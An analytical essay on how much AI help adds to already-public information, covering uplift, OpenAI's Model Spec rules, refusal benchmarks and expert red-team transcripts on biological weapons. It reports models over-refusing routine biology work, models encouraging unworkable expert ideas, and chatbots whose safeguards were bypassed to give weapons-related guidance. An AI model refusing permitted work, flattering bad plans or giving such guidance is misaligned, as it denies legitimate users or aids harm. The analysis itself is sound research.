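# What AI Help Can Add to Information That Is Already Public

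## What uplift is, and how a public-availability test works

Companies that develop AI language models train them to refuse some requests, such as a request for instructions to make a weapon. A common objection is that the same information is already on the web or in a library, so refusing protects nobody and annoys the many people who had an honest reason to ask. This objection infers that because the content is public, a model that repeats it gives nobody any new ability to do harm. That new ability is usually called uplift, and the conclusion holds only if the uplift is zero or close to it.

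### Uplift and the baseline

Uplift is the increase in what a person can achieve with AI help over what the same person could achieve without it. It is a difference between two quantities:

$$U = A(p, B + \text{AI}) - A(p, B)$$

Here $p$ is a person, $A$ is a measure of what that person achieves, such as the chance of finishing a task, and $B$ is the baseline, which is what the person has without the AI. An evaluator might set the baseline at a search engine, a university library, or the software of a given year. The formula does not include how alarming an answer looks, so a dull answer can give a great deal of uplift when an alarming one gives none.

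As a harmless example, suppose someone is restoring an early-1970s motorcycle whose factory manual is out of print. She asks an AI model for the valve clearance, the small gap the engine needs between each valve and the part that pushes it open, and the model gives the right figure. With that figure, she has a 95 per cent chance of setting the valves correctly this weekend (all the numbers here are invented). The uplift from the model's answer depends on how likely she was to succeed without it. If an earlier owner left her a photocopy of the manual, her chance was already 95 per cent and the uplift is zero. If she had only a search engine but knew exactly which engine she owns, her chance might have been 85 per cent, and the answer adds 10 percentage points. If she had the search engine but couldn't tell her engine from two similar ones the factory built that year, her chance might have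 been 30 per cent, and the answer adds 65 points.

Uplift also depends on the choice of $A$. The owner with the search engine would probably find the clearance by the following month, so her uplift is small if an evaluator measures her chance of ever succeeding and larger if the evaluator measures how many days she takes. Saving time is a convenience when working on a motorcycle, but in a dangerous project delay may itself be a protection, because a person who needs two years instead of two weeks has far more opportunities to give up.

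Baselines also change over time. Other AI models are now among the tools a person could use, and an evaluator has to decide whether to count them. If ten developers sell similar models and each counts the other nine in its baseline, all ten can truthfully report that their own model adds almost nothing, even if the ten together have changed a great deal. Evaluators can use a baseline without any AI to measure what the technology has done, and one that includes rival models to measure what one more release would do. An uplift figure quoted without its baseline is therefore incomplete.

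Another difficulty for a developer writing rules for a model is that $B$ is mostly invisible. OpenAI, in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), notes that a model rarely knows the user's full situation or intent, or what safeguards exist outside the model. The conversation doesn't show the photocopied manual on the workbench, for example. A general rule therefore has to assume a single baseline for everyone.

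### The test, and where OpenAI wrote it down

The public-availability test makes that assumption in the simplest way. Under this rule, a model may give a hazardous answer if its content is already easy to find in public. To apply it, a developer searches for the content of the proposed answer in places that count as public, estimates how much trouble an ordinary person would have finding it, and allows the answer if the trouble is small. The developer doesn't have to run an experiment or guess what this particular user has at home.

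The test stands in for measuring uplift, on the reasoning that if the person could have had the content anyway, the two terms in the formula are about equal and their difference is about zero. That reasoning depends on who is looking, since a trained chemist finds in a minute what a layperson would not know how to search for. It also depends on where "public" ends. A page at the top of the search results is public, but so in some sense is an untranslated thesis in the basement of one library. Most of the dispute is about a third condition, that the answer contains only content that somebody could look up.

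OpenAI put a version of the test in writing in May 2024, in the first draft of its *Model Spec* (2024), a public description of how it wants its models to behave. The draft was intended as guidance for the researchers and data labellers who prepare training material, and OpenAI had not yet used it in that form. Its rule on information hazards forbade the assistant to give instructions for creating chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. The rule then told the assistant to default to providing information that has reasonable uses other than such threats, or that is "generally easy to find online". Because of the "or", information that is easy to find qualifies even if it has no legitimate use.

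The prohibition and the default conflict when instructions have already been published, because the prohibition covers instructions and the default permits information that anyone can find. OpenAI did not write down which takes precedence. In one of its two examples, the assistant answers a question about the US government's list of regulated pathogens. In the other, the assistant refuses to help multiply a biological threat, but OpenAI did not state in the draft whether the refused content was easy to find.

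In the same draft, OpenAI barred the assistant from giving out private or sensitive information about a person "even if the information is available somewhere online". The assistant may give a public official's office phone number but must decline to give the personal one. OpenAI therefore treated public availability as a reason to answer in one area but not in another.

The 27 October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) no longer contained the availability clause. Under this edition, the assistant must not provide "detailed, actionable steps" for activities that are illicit or could harm people or property, which covers far more than weapons of mass destruction. Where information has both harmful and legitimate uses, the assistant should give neutral facts and leave out step-by-step instructions, calculations and "strategic insights" that could amplify the risk. In OpenAI's example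 of an illegal drug, the assistant may give a general overview but not a recipe with precise quantities, whatever reason the user offers.

Under this wording, whether an answer is allowed depends on its form, whereas in 2024 it depended partly on where the content could be found. A recipe available in every public library could arguably pass in 2024 but fails in 2025. The deletion doesn't show that OpenAI has stopped weighing availability, which it may still do in ways the public cannot see. OpenAI's commentary beside the new rule discusses balancing legitimate access against harm and doesn't mention availability, and the company describes the Spec as a target for behaviour, not a record of every internal policy distinction.

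Another part of the 2025 text still makes an uplift argument, with a document the user pastes in as the baseline. If the user asks for a translation or summary of that document, the assistant should normally comply even if it would have refused to write the document itself, except when it contains sexual content involving minors. OpenAI reasons that when the user already has the content, "the incremental risk for harm in transforming it is minimal", especially since many ordinary tools can translate or check spelling. The 2024 draft made a similar allowance, provided the assistant added no significant new information.

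OpenAI updated the Spec again on 18 August 2026. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describes changes mostly about teenagers, false premises and the limits of a model's capabilities, and announces no change to the rule on information hazards. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents a larger revision on 29 October as a reorganisation around underlying values, including harm minimisation. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new text with the old and found them "philosophically and practically similar" overall, which doesn't show whether any particular clause changed.

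### Five kinds of help in one garage

The remaining definitions also use the motorcycle example. The factory manual would have given the owner most of what she needs in one book. Without it, she has scattered fragments of public information and perhaps an AI model.

**Aggregation** is collecting scattered facts in one place without adding to them. The valve clearance is in a forum post from 2009, the right spark plug is in a plug maker's catalogue, and the oil quantity can be read in a photograph on an old auction listing. A dealer has scanned the parts catalogue with its exploded drawings. The owner asks the model for all the service data for her machine and gets a single sheet. Nobody has ever published those lines together, so the sheet itself is not public even though every line on it is. She saves the time she would have spent searching and gets any line she would not have known to look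 for.

**Synthesis** is combining facts into an inference or an ordered procedure that isn't in any source. On an ignition system of this age, adjusting the contact points shifts the ignition timing, so she has to set the points before the timing or do the timing twice. She can read about the points on one page and the timing on another, but no page has a repair plan for this model that runs from draining the stale fuel to the first start and puts each job ahead of the jobs that depend on it.

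Synthesis can also produce a new fact. The parts catalogue lists the same carburettor part number for her model and a sister model, whose manual is still in print. The sister model's fuel-level setting should therefore suit her carburettor. Both premises are public, but the conclusion may not be written anywhere. It may also be false, since the factory could have specified a different setting for the same part. An AI model can add an error this way as easily as a fact, and an owner who cannot check the inference will not know which she has received.

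**Filtering** is telling correct public sources from erroneous ones. For example, one forum poster has copied the maker's tightening figure for the cylinder-head bolts but written foot-pounds instead of newton-metres. Anyone who follows him will tighten the bolts more than a third too hard and may strip the threads. Another poster recommends a car oil whose friction-reducing additives can make this motorcycle's clutch slip, because the clutch runs in the engine oil. The bad advice is as easy to find as the good advice, often in the same thread, and nothing reliably marks it as wrong. Sometimes another poster did object, but four pages later. An experienced mechanic would notice that the torque figure looks wrong for a bolt of that size. A novice, meaning here a person with no training as a mechanic, would not, so a model helps the novice by rejecting the figure.

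**Tailoring** is fitting general information to one person's materials, equipment, skill and circumstances. This owner has no strobe lamp for setting the timing, but she can use an old method that needs only a battery and a small bulb, which she has. An earlier owner fitted a carburettor from a later year, and one bolt has already snapped. She reads wiring diagrams easily but has never held a torque wrench. The bulb method and advice on snapped bolts are public, but no page covers her particular combination of parts, tools and skills.

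A plan tailored to one person's motorcycle repair is never public in a literal sense. That alone doesn't defeat the availability test, because a plan can be new merely by mentioning her bulb. The uplift depends on what she could have done without the plan. If she could easily have adapted the general instructions herself, the uplift is trivial. If she would have given up on reading that the job needs a strobe lamp, the same plan gives her a running motorcycle.

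**Troubleshooting** is working out with the person why an attempt failed and what to change. She has followed the plan, but the engine still will not start. She tells the model that the spark is good. The model asks her to try the kick-starter a dozen times and then look at the plug. She reports that it is dry, so fuel is not reaching the cylinder. The model asks whether the carburettor bowl is full. It is, which points to a blocked passage inside the carburettor. Published fault-finding charts cover every branch of this exchange, but they do not include the fact that her plug is dry, which she had to find out by looking.

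She could have followed the chart alone. The model helps by choosing each check based on the last result and working out which of forty branches applies to a person who may not know the names of the parts. But it has only what she reports, whereas a mechanic would feel weak compression through the kick-starter. That sort of know-how, which people learn by practice or from a teacher and find hard to write down, is called tacit knowledge. Troubleshooting is also awkward for an availability test because the help builds up over several messages, so there is no single text to search for until someone decides whether to judge a fact, an answer or a whole conversation.

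Real answers mix these kinds. A plan that orders the jobs and allows for the snapped bolt involves both synthesis and tailoring. The distinctions are still useful because one kind may add a lot where another adds nothing, and a test that detects one may miss another.

OpenAI uses none of these names, but several limits in its 2025 text roughly match them. The assistant may translate text a user has pasted in, but it may not fetch restricted content from a link or title the user supplies, infer the missing parts of harmful instructions, or correct them. Inferring the missing parts is synthesis. Correcting the instructions is filtering if the error came from the source and troubleshooting if it came to light in an attempt. OpenAI also rules out improving a user's plan for an illicit project. Its privacy examples include a refusal to aggregate, in which the assistant won't compile the home addresses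 and identity numbers of a company's employees, even where the numbers have leaked online.

In another of its examples, a user asks for the volume of a spherical bomb of a given radius, and the assistant calculates it with a formula found in any school geometry book. A second user says he is building the bomb and wants the volume so that he can buy enough explosive, and the assistant must decline. OpenAI explains refusals of this kind by saying that helping would be an implicit endorsement, even where the assistant would have provided the same information in another context. That reason has nothing to do with uplift, which is zero for anyone with a geometry book. Someone who cares only about uplift would have to find the refusal pointless, or else argue that doing the calculation for this user, at that moment and for that purpose, adds something the geometry book does not.

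Every item in the garage raises the same question of whether help is public when all the facts in it are. A patient person could find each fact on the service sheet, each step of the plan, each correction and each branch of the fault-finding chart, so a public-availability test that took them one at a time would allow them all. But the owner now has a working motorcycle that she might not otherwise have had.

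## The view that repeating published information adds no danger

Someone who defends the availability test could agree that the motorcycle owner got real help and still deny that the same help matters on a dangerous subject. The AI model spared an honest amateur a frustrating month, but a person planning an attack has the patience to spend the month. The full argument has four steps:

1. The content is already public, in books, journals, forums or search results.
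2. A person determined to do harm will find it there, whether or not an AI model answers.
3. A refusal therefore stops only people who were not going to do harm, such as the curious, students, and defenders who study a threat in order to prepare for it.
4. Those people lose something and nobody gains any protection, so refusing costs more than it protects.

In the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Was AI a catalyst in the Cybertruck explosion?* (2025), the philosopher of technology David Gunkel said that people could have raised the same worry about public libraries thirty or forty years ago that they now raise about AI, and few people would want librarians to lock up the chemistry shelves. Pearl (2026), in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*, applied the same reasoning to a report that members of the armed group Boko Haram had asked a chatbot about motorcycle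 jumping before an attack. He wrote that a reputable book would probably have helped them too, "no AI needed".

The fourth step compares two costs. Suppose that $n$ honest people ask and each loses $c$ when the model refuses. Another $m$ people ask with bad intentions, and an answer would raise each one's chance of success by the uplift $U$, with harm $H$ from each success. If refusals work, refusing is worthwhile when

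$$m \cdot U \cdot H > n \cdot c$$

If $U$ is zero, the left side is zero, and refusal isn't justified if it burdens honest users at all. If $U$ is small, the answer depends on $H$. In an invented example, refusal takes half an hour from each of 100,000 honest users, or about 25 working years in total. It also takes away a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing a thousand people from each of ten malicious users, which saves ten lives on average. So for the most dangerous subjects, the view holds only if the uplift is almost exactly zero, though it can still hold with a little uplift where the worst outcome is modest.

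### How developers have used the argument

OpenAI made this argument after an explosion in Las Vegas. On 1 January 2025 Matthew Livelsberger, a US Army Special Forces soldier, shot himself in a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump International Hotel just before the vehicle exploded, injuring seven people. According to CBS News' *Tesla Cybertruck bomber used ChatGPT to plan Las Vegas attack, police say*, Sheriff Kevin McMahill told reporters that Livelsberger had used ChatGPT in his planning, including to ask about explosives. McMahill called this a "game changer" and the first case he knew of on US soil in which ChatGPT helped someone "build a particular device". OpenAI replied that "ChatGPT responded with information already publicly available on the internet" and that the chatbot had warned against harmful or illegal activities.

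Several outside experts sided with OpenAI. Andrew Maynard, who studies new technologies at Arizona State University, told the Las Vegas Review-Journal that "there's nothing there that he couldn't have found elsewhere", though he would worry if a chatbot had produced hard-to-get information about a biological weapon. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, thought the alarm over ChatGPT distracted people from asking why Livelsberger did it. Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at Berkeley, disagreed. She thought some of the answers were things "you want the model to just shut down", and that if OpenAI didn't want its model to give them, its controls had failed even if the facts were available elsewhere.

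OpenAI used the same defence in 2026. A gunman had killed two people at Florida State University the year before, and the authorities said ChatGPT had given him information about timing, place and weapons. In April, Fortune (2026) quoted an OpenAI spokeswoman as saying that ChatGPT had given factual responses with information "that could be found broadly across public sources on the internet". OpenAI repeated that wording in May, when PBS covered a lawsuit over the shooting, and Engadget's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged 'exploitation of users'* quotes it again in covering the state's own suit.

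By then OpenAI had dropped the availability clause from its Model Spec. But a company can consistently believe that public availability is a poor rule for deciding what a model should answer and a good defense against the claim that an answer caused a death.

Also in April 2026, the New York Times asked three developers about chatbot transcripts that had alarmed biosecurity scientists. The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) reprints the article, in which all three companies say that the chats lacked the detail needed to cause harm. Google said that its biology experts had reviewed one scientist's chats with an earlier Gemini model and found the information publicly available and not harmful. OpenAI made a claim about uplift, saying that one ChatGPT exchange did not "meaningfully increase someone's ability to cause real-world harm". It cited public availability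 only in a different case, that of a doctor in Gujarat whom Indian police had accused of plotting an attack with a toxin. OpenAI said that, according to public reports, he had sought information already accessible online.

In Anthropic's reported reply, Alexandra Sanderford, one of its safety leaders, said there was "an enormous difference" between plausible-sounding text and "what they'd need to act". The reply didn't argue that the information was already public. That is a separate question, because a published document could contain what someone needs to act and a secret one could lack it.

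Google also said that its newest models would no longer answer the "more serious" inquiries, including a request for a virus protocol. The article doesn't report that Google called the answer to that request public. If it was public, Google has decided that public availability is not always enough reason for a model to answer.

### Each fact, or the help as a whole

Replies like OpenAI's can lead people to confuse two claims. The first is that each fact in the answer appears on some public page. The second is that this person could have got as much help without the AI, which amounts to saying that the uplift was zero. Anyone with a search engine can check the first claim, but a search cannot settle the second. The first supports the second only if the person could have found, chosen and put together the facts with little trouble.

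In the Las Vegas case, OpenAI's statement about facts and McMahill's statement about help can both be true. Maynard's remark is closer to a claim about help, because it concerns what Livelsberger could have found, though not whether he would have bothered to look. Livelsberger's military background supports OpenAI's position. As a decorated Special Forces soldier, he presumably knew more about weapons than most people, which left less for a chatbot to add.

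A Las Vegas Review-Journal reporter put Livelsberger's 22 questions to ChatGPT, which answered 21 in depth and declined one, all in under eight minutes. Gunkel pointed out that with a search engine, Livelsberger would have had to sort through results and read documents to find each answer. But the newspaper didn't time anyone doing that, so its test doesn't show how much time ChatGPT saves.

According to The Decoder, the plaintiffs in the Florida lawsuit also dispute the claim about help, describing ChatGPT as an active product that shapes conversations and does not just respond to questions. If they are right, searching for each fact would not reveal all the help the gunman received. OpenAI's reply does not address this, except to say that ChatGPT did not encourage or promote harmful activity.

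### Marginal risk

A more careful version of the claim about help appears in the debate over open models, whose developers publish the weights (the numbers that training produces) so that anyone can run a copy. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) asked critics of these models to show marginal risk, meaning how much open models increase the danger of deliberate misuse beyond that from closed models or existing technology such as web search. Marginal risk resembles uplift but applies to a whole society, so it also depends on how many people would misuse a model and how well others can defend themselves.

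Kapoor and colleagues' framework has six steps. The analyst names the threat, including the attackers and their resources, then describes the risk and the defences that exist without open models. The analyst then gives evidence of the added risk, estimates how hard it would be to defend against, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to bioweapons, against these steps and found the analysis incomplete in six, including one on biosecurity. They noted that open models can give accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics, but that the same information is on the internet. They also cited two early studies, one of them a planning exercise by the research organisation RAND, which found that models gave no significant advantage over internet access for getting the information needed for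 a biological attack.

This puts the burden of proof on those who allege danger, which favors the view that refusal is pointless. But Kapoor and colleagues said explicitly that an incomplete analysis isn't necessarily wrong. The six studies neither showed an added risk nor ruled one out.

They also assessed two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk low for software that finds security holes automatically, because attackers already had such tools and defenders can use the new ones too. They judged it considerable for faked sexual images of real people. Photoshop had made such fakes possible for years, but a specially adapted open model now let non-experts make images of a specific person far more easily. By that reasoning, AI can make something much more dangerous even if it was already possible, which undercuts the second step of the argument, at least for people who are not very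 determined.

The framework doesn't fully apply to refusals either. Kapoor and colleagues wrote it for the release of model weights, which a developer can't undo, whereas the developer of a hosted model can change its refusals later. They added that it is an incomplete guide even to release decisions, because it doesn't explain how to weigh benefits against marginal risk and leaves out unforeseen dangers.

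Other researchers soon took it up. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, lists the six steps and repeats the advice to think about risk relative to closed models or earlier technologies. The phrase has since changed meaning. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) states that generic language models pose "only a marginal biorisk over standard internet search". In the 2024 paper "marginal" meant "additional", and an additional risk could be large. Here it means "small", and the supporting work dates from 2023 and 2024.

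RAND has since published a different judgement, writing in a 2025 report quoted by Futurism that models released in 2024 "can meaningfully contribute to biological weapons development". Kapoor and colleagues had expected marginal risk to change as models improved, so a finding about one year's models can't settle the question for the next year's.

### What refusal costs

The strongest recent evidence for the view concerns the honest people in the third and fourth steps of its argument. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 141 protein-design prompts arranged in groups of three. Within each group, only the target protein changed, from an ordinary human protein to one from a dangerous organism or a toxin. The models' outright refusal rates ranged from 0.1 to 94.6 per cent. The researchers point out that when an AI model runs a chain of design tools, a refusal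 at any step ends the whole job.

Models that refused more often were not reliably better at judging risk. xAI's Grok 4.20 distinguished the risk levels best but ranked seventh in how often it refused. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65 per cent lower at distinguishing them than earlier versions and was no better at detecting the riskier requests.

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it on 61 routine tasks adapted from published biology and 46 invented scenarios that hid a hazard, often in an attached data file. Refusal rates ranged from 7 to 74 per cent on the routine tasks and from 1 to 62 per cent on the hidden hazards, and nearly every combination refused the routine tasks more often. Most refusals came from filters that block a request before the model has reasoned about it, and the researchers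 think these filters react to alarming words. GPT-5.5's filter stopped 40 per cent of the routine tasks, while the model declined 4 per cent.

This fits the third step, since someone hiding their purpose can leave out the alarming word that an honest biologist would use. But it is weaker evidence about published information. In both studies the researchers asked models to do new work, such as designing a protein or analysing a data file, and refusing to do that is different from refusing to repeat a textbook. Wintermute and colleagues also say that the routine tasks are not perfectly safe, only that refusing them is stricter than the safeguards at scientific journals. Many of the researchers work at companies that build or use AI for biology, and they may have commercial reasons to want fewer refusals. Still, Sanderford told the New York Times that Anthropic was "accepting some over-refusal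 out of an abundance of caution" for biological prompts.

Some who hold the view prefer other safeguards. Kapoor and colleagues suggested that access to information may not be the main obstacle to a biological attack, and that stronger safeguards might be possible at later steps between information and a weapon. The heads of several AI companies now support one such measure. In a letter that Fortune (2026) reported on in June, they asked Congress to require firms that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their orders, which some already do voluntarily. Screening doesn't depend on where a customer got information, so it works equally well against someone who used a library. However, it would justify ending AI refusals only if it caught nearly everyone a refusal would have stopped.

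The harm done by refusing legitimate requests also depends on how selective the filter is. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) describes a test on 300 harmless protein prompts, in which the general-purpose filter Llama Guard 3 blocked 11.3 per cent and a filter built for biology blocked 1.0 per cent. The biology filter still caught 92 per cent of dangerous requests that the testers had disguised as legitimate research. A developer who can refuse that selectively has a much smaller $n \cdot c$, so refusing becomes worthwhile at a much lower level of uplift.

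## The view that an answer can add what no page contains

The motorcycle owner could go to a mechanic. Nearly everything he knows about her motorcycle is in manuals she could buy, but she would still pay him because he knows which manual applies, which job to do first and which forum advice to ignore. Accountants likewise make a living from tax laws that anyone can read.

People who expect real uplift from AI models often reason from cases like these. The client pays someone to select and order information, fit it to the client's needs, and correct errors, and a developer can now offer something like that service to millions of people for almost nothing. Even if every fact in an answer is already on the web, it doesn't follow that the service was also available to the public.

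Expert help with a dangerous project was never publicly available, because human experts can refuse. A microbiologist whom a stranger asks for help with a weapon will turn him down and may call the police. Without AI, the stranger therefore has the library but not a person who could explain it to him. Seth Donoughe of SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, made a similar point in coverage of NBC News' *ChatGPT safety systems can be bypassed to get weapons instructions* (2025), which reported tests of four OpenAI models. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Models Caught Handing Out Weapons Instructions*, he thinks lack of access to top experts was a major obstacle in the past. The blog Awesome Capital (2025) quotes him as saying that leading models are "dramatically expanding the pool of people who have access to rare expertise". On this argument, a developer whose model refuses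 is doing what the microbiologist does, and both can refuse without believing that the facts are secret.

OpenAI has reasoned this way about biology. In June 2025 its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, told Fortune (2025) that the company did not yet expect completely new biological threats and was "more worried about replicating things that experts already are very familiar with." Much of what experts know well is in print, so his worry makes sense only if help with published material can count as uplift. OpenAI later defended itself over the Florida shooting by saying that its answers were in public sources. That defence may be consistent with Heidecke's worry, since a shooting takes far less expertise than a biological attack.

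The US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology drew the opposite inference in January 2024. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) quotes its conclusion that language models did not significantly increase the risk of a bioweapon because they "do not provide new information" beyond what is on the internet. Someone who believes a model can act as an adviser can accept that premise and reject the conclusion. The paper makes a stronger argument of its own, that access to information is only one step in a long chain and that nobody had yet shown how better access raises the risk across the whole chain.

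### Questions the user did not ask

In the summer of 2025, David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who has advised the US government on biological threats, tested an unreleased chatbot for its developer. He told the New York Times that the chatbot explained how to make a known pathogen harder to treat, then described a plan for using the pathogen, including a security lapse that an attacker could exploit and ways to avoid being caught. "It was answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it," he said. He thought the safeguards the developer added after his test were insufficient, but would not name the developer, citing a confidentiality agreement.

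Suppose the motorcycle owner asks only for the valve clearance. The model gives it and adds that a fuel tank left standing for years has probably rusted inside, and that flakes of rust will block the carburettor unless she cleans the tank first. Hundreds of pages give this advice. She would find it in a minute if she looked, but she has no reason to look, because she doesn't know that old tanks rust from the inside. Without the model, her chance of getting the advice is

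$$P(\text{gets it}) = P(\text{looks for it}) \times P(\text{finds it} \mid \text{looks for it})$$

A public-availability test estimates the chance that a user would find the advice if she looked for it, but not the chance that she would look. The developer running the test already has the answer, so he knows exactly what to search for. Suppose a user would find the advice 95 per cent of the time if she looked, but would look only 10 per cent of the time. Her chance of getting it without the model is then 9.5 per cent. If the model always volunteers the advice, the uplift is about 90 percentage points, whereas an estimate based on the test would be 5. These numbers are invented, but the gap between the true uplift and the test's estimate will be large whenever a fact is easy to find but hard to think of looking for.

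The argument has weak points. Pages also contain advice that readers weren't looking for, and a good restoration guide would probably mention rust in its first chapter. The first factor should therefore include the chance that she comes across the advice while reading about something else, which could be high for anyone who reads a whole book and low for anyone who reads search results. Relman's surprise also reflects his own background. He knows more than almost anyone about dangerous microbes, but he may never have had a reason to think about gaps in security, while someone planning an attack might think about little else. Finally, a suggestion adds something only if it is good. Relman found the plan chilling, but nobody could responsibly test whether it would have worked.

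### Brent and McKelvey on what words can carry

An old reply to the adviser argument is that the most valuable part of expertise is never put into words. The economist Friedrich Hayek and the scientist and philosopher Michael Polanyi both wrote about such knowledge, and assessments of biological risk have often treated the lack of it as a barrier that a chatbot cannot overcome. The most detailed criticism of that assumption is *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), a paper published by RAND.

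An earlier version from June, Brent and McKelvey's *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk* (2025), argues that existing safety assessments wrongly assume that making a biological weapon requires tacit knowledge, and that their benchmarks overlook how AI can help both untrained and skilled people. The two then try to show that tacit knowledge is less of a barrier than it seems. According to Stephen Turner of the University of Virginia in *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), Brent and McKelvey break tacit knowledge down into separate capabilities and argue that people can make each one explicit, so that a model might give guidance on it in words.

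Brent and McKelvey's main case is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian ultranationalist who bombed Oslo in 2011. He had no scientific training, learned from the internet, and took a difficult technical project from the first idea to a working device. According to Turner, Breivik stressed in his notes that following written instructions was not enough. He had to choose between alternatives, work around practical limits and deal with repeated problems. From this case and past efforts to write down how laboratories produce viruses, Brent and McKelvey drew up "elements of success", the parts of a technical project that a language model can describe, including acquiring materials and carrying out procedures.

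They then asked three models from 2024, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about a difficult stage in producing a live virus. They judged the answers accurate and concluded that such models could already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon.

The Breivik case counts both for and against Brent and McKelvey's argument. It is good evidence that a determined amateur can acquire difficult skills without a teacher. But he did it in 2011 with no AI model, which is what defenders of the availability test say a determined person will do. If an evaluator measured only whether he succeeded, his uplift from a chatbot would have been zero. The people who matter for Brent and McKelvey's conclusion are those who started a similar project and gave up at the third failure, and a case study of a man who succeeded doesn't include them. A chatbot might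 also have shortened the work, but the case can't show by how much.

The definition of tacit knowledge is also a problem. In Turner's summary, knowledge stops being tacit once somebody puts it into words, so Brent and McKelvey can move any skill out of the tacit category by describing it. That doesn't show whether a novice could perform the skill after reading the description, which depends on how people do at the workbench. Turner asks whether AI lowers the barrier or "just makes the explicit parts of the workflow look deceptively easy". Brent and McKelvey also rely on an assertion that Breivik's work was more complex than the laboratory manipulations used with animal viruses. Even if it was, a more complex task can tolerate more error than a simpler one.

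The evidence from the models in RAND's December 2025 paper consists of dialogues assessed by the two experts who wrote it. The paper did not compare people who used the models with people who did not. The dialogues are evidence against the claim that models get this material badly wrong, and they are stronger evidence because the models were already old when the paper was published. They don't show how much of the same guidance a patient reader could have found in journals.

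### Experts who read the transcripts

Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave the New York Times conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. He has warned about synthetic biology for years, has consulted for both Anthropic and OpenAI, and wants companies to reserve much more biological information for approved users. In 2023 he used a chatbot's instructions to gather the unassembled components of a pathogen, which a colleague took to a White House meeting in a box. That showed what a genetic engineer could collect with a chatbot's help, but not whether the help made a difference. He would presumably have collected the same components without it.

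The newer transcripts, as The Star describes them, contain several kinds of help that go beyond repeating a page. In one, Gemini listed threats to an industry and estimated the economic damage from each, a selection somebody would otherwise have to make. In another, ChatGPT declined to model how a biological material would spread, saying the result would be too easy to misuse, and then modelled the spread of pollen. Claude gave a recipe for a toxin that the article calls new. Esvelt thought a biologist could adapt it to people fairly easily, and Anthropic disagreed. If the toxin was new, a public-availability test would have worked here, because a search would have found no page matching the answer.

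A scientist in the Midwest, who spoke to the newspaper anonymously, asked Google's Deep Research for a protocol for making a virus. The tool, which searches the web and writes reports, returned 8,000 words. He said they were not entirely accurate but could still have significantly helped someone with malicious intent. Since the tool works from web pages, this is about as close as the transcripts come to a pure case of aggregation and synthesis.

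The newspaper showed the transcripts to seven experts in virology and biosecurity. Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security called some of the strategies "remarkably creative and realistic". Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert, thought the logistical details could help skilled biologists refine a plan. Analysts cited by GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, thought the transcripts showed how chatbots help users combine open-source information, check whether a plan is feasible and put its steps in order. They said this makes people with some relevant background more confident. Confidence can strongly influence whether someone continues, although a person can be confident in a plan that would fail.

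All of these are judgements about text. The article reports no comparison with what the same users could have put together using a search engine, and Esvelt chose which conversations to hand over, so nobody can tell how typical they are. Experts also fill in gaps as they read. A virologist who knows what a vague step must mean may rate the instructions as usable when a novice would be stuck. Experts can err in the other direction too, by dismissing an answer for leaving out a detail that a novice could have got by asking one more question.

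The Wall Street Journal reported in July 2026 that hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT about biological weapons and poisons since the previous summer. These were real users rather than testers, though CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) notes that similar prompts to other companies' chatbots may have been stress tests. Experts in biology and terrorism who reviewed the exchanges found some answers dangerously accurate. Accounts of the report differ on who said that someone with high-school biology could follow the instructions. Herald Business attributes the claim to the outside reviewers, whereas The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* attributes it to OpenAI's own employees.

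If the opinion came from employees, it would carry extra weight, because they had a commercial reason to play the answers down. But the claim is about understanding instructions, and a high-school student can understand many instructions that she couldn't carry out. None of the accounts gives a baseline. The Decoder calls it an open question whether chatbots add risk with fast, tailored knowledge or only make existing information easier to find. These possibilities overlap, because making information easier to find is uplift for a person who would never have found it otherwise.

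### How good the adviser is

The comparison with a mechanic assumes that the model is good at a mechanic's work, and the evidence on that is mixed. Stef Batalis, a biotechnology expert at Georgetown University, reviewed ten answers that one of OpenAI's open models gave to NBC News. Awesome Capital reports that the individual steps were correct but came from different sources and would not have worked together. A repair plan would fail in the same way if half its steps suited the owner's engine and half suited a similar engine from the same year, even though every step matched a manual. A public-availability test would find each step without checking whether the steps work together, so it would overstate the danger of this answer and can understate the danger of a better one.

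AI models are also weak at correcting bad ideas. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* describes evaluations in which Anthropic gave biology experts access to its models, including Mythos. When an expert proposed an idea that couldn't work, the model often encouraged it and added detail. When experts were asked to produce a detailed plan for a catastrophic agent with Mythos, every plan had flaws, and one evaluator said that some suggested steps would guarantee failure.

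Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University, who collected oral histories from people in Cold War weapons programmes, concludes from such results that users who need a model's help won't know when its advice is bad. This is a serious problem for the adviser argument, but it applies to the web as well, so the model gives uplift if it is wrong less often than the pages the novice would have trusted. The problem is also smaller when mistakes show up quickly. The motorcycle owner finds out within minutes that the engine won't start, and she can ask the model why. A failed experiment in biology may take weeks to show and have a dozen possible causes.

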